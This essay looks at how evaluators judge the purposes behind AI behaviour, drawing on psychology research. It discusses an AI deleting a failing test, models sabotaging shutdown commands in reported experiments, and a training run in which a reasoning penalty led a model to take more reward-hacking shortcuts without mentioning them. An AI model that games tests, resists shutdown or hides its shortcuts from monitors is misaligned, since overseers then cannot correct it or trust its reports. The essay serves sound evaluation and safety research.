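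Researchers would first need a dependable way to weaken inhibition. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) took several useful precautions in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. Their participants practised an inhibition task thoroughly, then did it before and after an hour of a demanding Stroop task. The study compared them with people who had done a similar task that required less inhibition. An experiment on purpose-based explanations could take the same precautions, as long as it analysed all participants, not only those whose inhibition had changed as planned.

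## Quick judgements about why an AI system did something

Some people have to judge purposes quickly for their jobs. Companies and government institutes test AI systems by giving them tasks and reading records of what the systems did. A record may include the instructions, the commands the system ran and the reasoning it wrote. An evaluator who finds something troubling has to say why it happened, and may have hundreds more records to read.

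Suppose a programmer tells an AI system to make some software pass its tests, and the system deletes the one test that keeps failing. An evaluator could explain this in three ways:

- The system pursued a goal of its own, such as appearing to succeed.
- It followed an ambiguous instruction, since the software does pass all the tests that are left.
- It repeated a trained habit. Developers reward many systems for successful results during training, and deleting tests may have earned rewards.

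If the suppression claim holds for these judgements, evaluators can be expected to think of the system's goal first, and to settle on it too often when they are hurried or have weak inhibition. No published study appears to have measured inhibition in people who evaluate AI systems, or tested whether hurrying makes them see more goals in such records. The closest evidence comes from research on how people judge each other's actions.

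### When a goal is the right explanation

Rejecting every purpose-based explanation is always correct for rocks and rivers, but it would fail with AI systems. People give these systems goals in their instructions, and training can produce systems that keep working towards a result when circumstances change. An evaluator who never attributes a goal will miss the cases in which a system pursued one. Strong inhibition could do harm if it led an evaluator to suppress a correct explanation.

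Wright's test also gives a different result for an AI system than for rain. Rain fails because it does not fall as a result of helping plants. But if deleting tests led to rewards during training, the system now deletes tests partly because of what doing so achieved. Training shaped this habit as natural selection shaped eyes. So even a trained habit can have a purpose-based explanation in Wright's sense, although the system may have no plan.

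An evaluator could check whether the system has more than a habit by preventing it from deleting the test. A system with the goal of appearing to succeed should then find another way, perhaps by changing the program that reports the results, while one with a narrow habit should keep trying to delete the test or stop.

Psychologists know that earthworms do not tunnel in order to aerate the soil, so they can count a participant's mistakes. But usually nobody knows for certain why an AI system did something, so researchers can measure an evaluator's accuracy only with records of behaviour whose cause they know, for example because they gave the system a hidden goal themselves.

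### Hurried and drunk judgements about people

In 2008, Evelyn Rosset asked people about actions that can be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire". Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the actions to be intentional. When Rosset asked other people to describe such actions and didn't mention accidents, they also tended to describe them as intentional. Rosset proposed that people see actions as intentional by default and need more thought to see them as accidents.

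Rosset's participants chose between two interpretations, so a habit of saying yes explains the result less easily than it explains results from true-or-false statements. Guessing could still explain it, because random guesses pull answers towards 50%. If unhurried people call fewer than half of the actions intentional, guessing under time pressure will raise that share.

The effect has also been hard to reproduce. *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes and Sandry, 2012) found that hurrying participants did not make them more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the opposite of what Rosset's proposal predicts. In two experiments published in 2024, people held something in working memory while they judged ambiguous actions, and this had no effect on how many they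 called intentional.

Drunk people did call more actions intentional than sober people in an experiment reported in *There Is No Such Thing as an Accident* (Bègue, Bushman and colleagues, 2010). The experiment was disguised as a food tasting. Some participants drank enough alcohol to reach a blood level of about 0.10% and others drank none, and half of each group believed they had drunk alcohol. They all then judged actions such as "She cut him off in traffic". According to the British Psychological Society, being told they were drinking alcohol made no difference to people's judgements, so their expectations do not explain the result.

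Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing inhibition directly, and Bègue and colleagues argue that people need effort and control to overcome the bias. But alcohol also narrows attention. A drunk person may fail to suppress the idea that the driver acted on purpose, or may never consider that the driver didn't see the other car. Alcohol would have the same effect on the answers either way.

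Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, apply a similar idea to nonhuman things such as animals and machines. They propose that people first interpret these things using what they know best, themselves and other humans, and then correct that interpretation with whatever else they know about the thing. They expect people to rely more on the human-like interpretation when they badly want to understand or predict something, or when they lack company.

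Evaluators are trying to predict what a system will do, so the first of these motives should be strong. The theory also gives knowledge a larger role than the suppression claim does. An evaluator who knows nothing about training can't correct their first reading, even with extra time and good self-control.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged a shutdown command so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Small Wars Journal (2025) wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had done so in 79 of 100 runs, and that this "indicates a dangerous capacity for self-preservation". The count is good evidence that the model interfered with the shutdown, but it doesn't show why.

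Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the reason, mainly using the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model used a command to request one maths problem at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. To comply, the model had to make that request and abandon the task.

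The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately.

| Situation | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instruction beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, and a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
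| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task is finished | 100% |

If the model valued its own survival above its instructions, it should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and still resisted after finishing the task. If unclear instructions caused the resistance, it should have disappeared once the priorities were clear or the task was done. The results fit the second explanation much better. When the priorities were clear, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

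The results do not rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation, and the researchers accept that a mild preference is possible. A model with such a tendency might still obey a clear order. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

The clearer instruction set the priority, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The strict scoring had counted these attempts to comply as failures. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

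Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it, even when an instruction said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own setup and found it worked less well than the wording they had written.

A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance varied greatly between models and depended on the clarity and strength of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the developer's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A few records from one version of the test therefore provide little basis for predicting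 what a model would do in another.

Some readers of the Google DeepMind analysis objected that its explanation still involves a goal. A model that renames the shutdown file in order to finish its maths problems is removing an obstacle to that goal. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody turns the machine off, so systems with different tasks could all learn to resist shutdown. One reader also doubted that the instructions were very ambiguous, since a pupil told to give up a pen if somebody comes to take it would not normally hide the pen.

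One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. The maths was very easy and the shutdown notice was dramatic, so the model may have treated the notice as part of the puzzle. This possibility appeared in its written reasoning in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of such runs when it had been told to allow a shutdown.

The objection about goals is partly right, because the model seemed to be working towards finishing the task, but that goal came from the user. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, a clearer instruction can make it safer. A goal built in by training might persist whatever the user said. Researchers could test this by training a model to value some result, then clearly ordering it to allow shutdown. One member of the Google DeepMind team expected more resistance in that case.

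The evaluator's three explanations can therefore overlap. The most accurate short answer is that the model was trying to finish its task and the instructions did not make clear when to stop. "It wanted to survive" was probably wrong, but "it had no goal" would also have been wrong.

### A penalty on written reasoning

People who judged the shutdown case quickly probably saw too much purpose in it, but an evaluator could easily see too little in another case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing what the developers wanted. For instance, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that only prints the answers to the test cases.

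Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

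Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts. It would then take 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in words about shortcuts would therefore have another cause, such as the model writing less about each one. An evaluator who judged the model by those words would think it was taking far fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

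Training could explain why the model used shortcuts without mentioning them. Reasoning that mentioned shortcuts earned a lower score, so training made such reasoning rarer, while solutions that used shortcuts could still earn high scores. The model could learn to leave out the words without aiming to deceive a reader. An evaluator who discovered the unmentioned shortcuts might instead conclude that the model had learned to hide its cheating, but that explanation is more complicated and makes different predictions.

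| Test | If the model conceals shortcuts on purpose | If it has only learned to leave out the words |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that nobody will read its reasoning | It mentions shortcuts more often | Little change |
| Ask it to discuss somebody else's shortcut | It uses the words normally | It may avoid the words here too |
| Ask it directly whether it took a shortcut | It often denies it | It often admits it |

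These predictions are not certain. For example, a model that conceals on purpose might not believe its reasoning is private, and a model that has only learned to leave out certain words might avoid them when answering a direct question.

In a similar Google run in which the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but it does not show what the model learned, since a penalty could train either a habit of leaving shortcuts out or an aim of hiding them. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

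On either account, someone reading the records faces a similar danger. An evaluator who recognised shortcuts only when the reasoning mentioned them would have caught about 89% at the start of training and 64% at the end. Spending more time on each record would help only if the evaluator also checked the solutions. Knowing about the penalty would give the evaluator a reason to check.

### A warning from research on apes

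*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they had not worked out how often an ape would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

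Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming rely too much on striking examples, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and describe their results in language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did. The researchers presented this as a warning that AI systems may hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions.

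They suggest replacing the alarming story in such experiments with a harmless one. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, may waver in the same way. If it does, the wavering in the first case is not evidence of a wish to survive. They want better methods because they take seriously the risk that AI systems could scheme.

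The researchers criticized here had weeks or months to think, so time does not guarantee a better explanation. Similarly, adults in the experiments on purposes accepted some purpose-based explanations however quickly they had to answer. Summerfield and colleagues point to motivated reasoning as one cause, which is a problem of belief more than of inhibition, because many researchers in this field already believe that AI is dangerous.

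A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave. But some tests have a narrower aim. If a company says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear failure disproves the claim, even without a control group. The researcher also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors who can play many parts, and the researcher replied that the part still matters. If a model usually plays the same helpful assistant, describing what that assistant wants may be the best way to predict what the model will do.

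The reply is persuasive about tests that look for a single failure. It is less persuasive when evaluators have to explain a failure, because one record rarely rules out other explanations. The defence of mental language also offers a way to check such explanations, by testing whether the supposed desire predicts what the model does next. In the shutdown experiments, a desire to finish the task predicted the results well, while a strong desire to survive predicted them badly.

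### How false alarms add up

Even a modest increase in over-attribution can matter a lot when real cases are rare. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the rates in AI evaluators. Suppose evaluators read 1,000 records, and in 50 of them the system pursued a goal its user had not given it. Evaluators flag the records in which they think this happened. A hit is a correct flag, and a false alarm is a flag on one of the other 950 records.

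| Invented example | With enough time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Real cases flagged | 40 | 42.5 |
| Other records flagged | 95 | 237.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 15% |

The share of flags that are correct is 40 ÷ (40 + 95) in the first column and 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 237.5) in the second. The hit rate is slightly higher in the second column because someone more inclined to see goals will also notice a few more real ones. People accept more false statements of several kinds when hurried, so the false-alarm rate could rise even if hurry has no special effect on judgements about goals.

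The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common real cases are. If 500 of the 1,000 records were real cases and the rates stayed the same, 89% of flags made with enough time would be correct, compared with 77% of those made in a hurry.

A low share of correct flags may also be worth accepting. In the example, hurried evaluators find 2.5 more real cases but raise 142.5 more false alarms, or 57 for each extra case. Those extra false alarms might be acceptable if a missed case could lead to serious harm and a second reader can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes.

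But evaluators with enough time could do better by deliberately flagging more records. The standard statistical model assumes that the strength of evidence in each kind of record follows a bell curve. Under that model, they could raise their hit rate to 85% with a false-alarm rate of about 14%, or roughly 130 false alarms instead of 237.5. In this example, hurry makes evaluators more likely to see a goal and also worse at telling the two kinds of record apart.

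### What evaluators could do

Control cases have the best support, because they helped identify the cause in both examples from Google. Where possible, evaluators should run the system again with one thing changed, such as the priority of an instruction or the timing of a shutdown. This test does not depend on any theory about inhibition.

Organisations can also test the evaluators by mixing in records whose causes are known. These should include real hidden goals as well as unclear instructions and trained habits, or evaluators could get a perfect score by rejecting every goal. The test has to be fairly large. If evaluators wrongly flag 10 out of 100 records that contain no hidden goal, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 25%, but not from one of 15%.

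Moderate but indirect evidence supports telling evaluators how a system was trained, as well as giving them time. Students' knowledge of natural selection predicted their judgements about purposes better than their Stroop scores did, and a reader who did not know about Google's accidental penalty would have had little chance of guessing it. The evidence for extra time alone is weaker, because studies have failed to reproduce Rosset's result. Evaluators should know what the training rewarded and penalised, what the system's full instructions were, and whether any penalty applied to its written reasoning.

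Asking evaluators to write down a rival explanation before they judge an AI system might improve their judgements, but no study of such evaluators appears to have tested this. It might help those who would otherwise not think of an alternative, which is how one interpretation of the alcohol results explains drunk people's judgements. It could also make evaluators too ready to excuse a system, since almost any behaviour can be blamed on an unclear instruction. To reduce that risk, they could write down what each explanation predicts, then look for records or run a test where the predictions differ.

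The evidence does not support choosing evaluators by their scores on the Stroop task or the Cognitive Reflection Test, because neither reliably predicts how well a person inhibits purpose-based explanations. Testing candidates on records of AI behaviour whose causes are already known would directly measure the skill they need.
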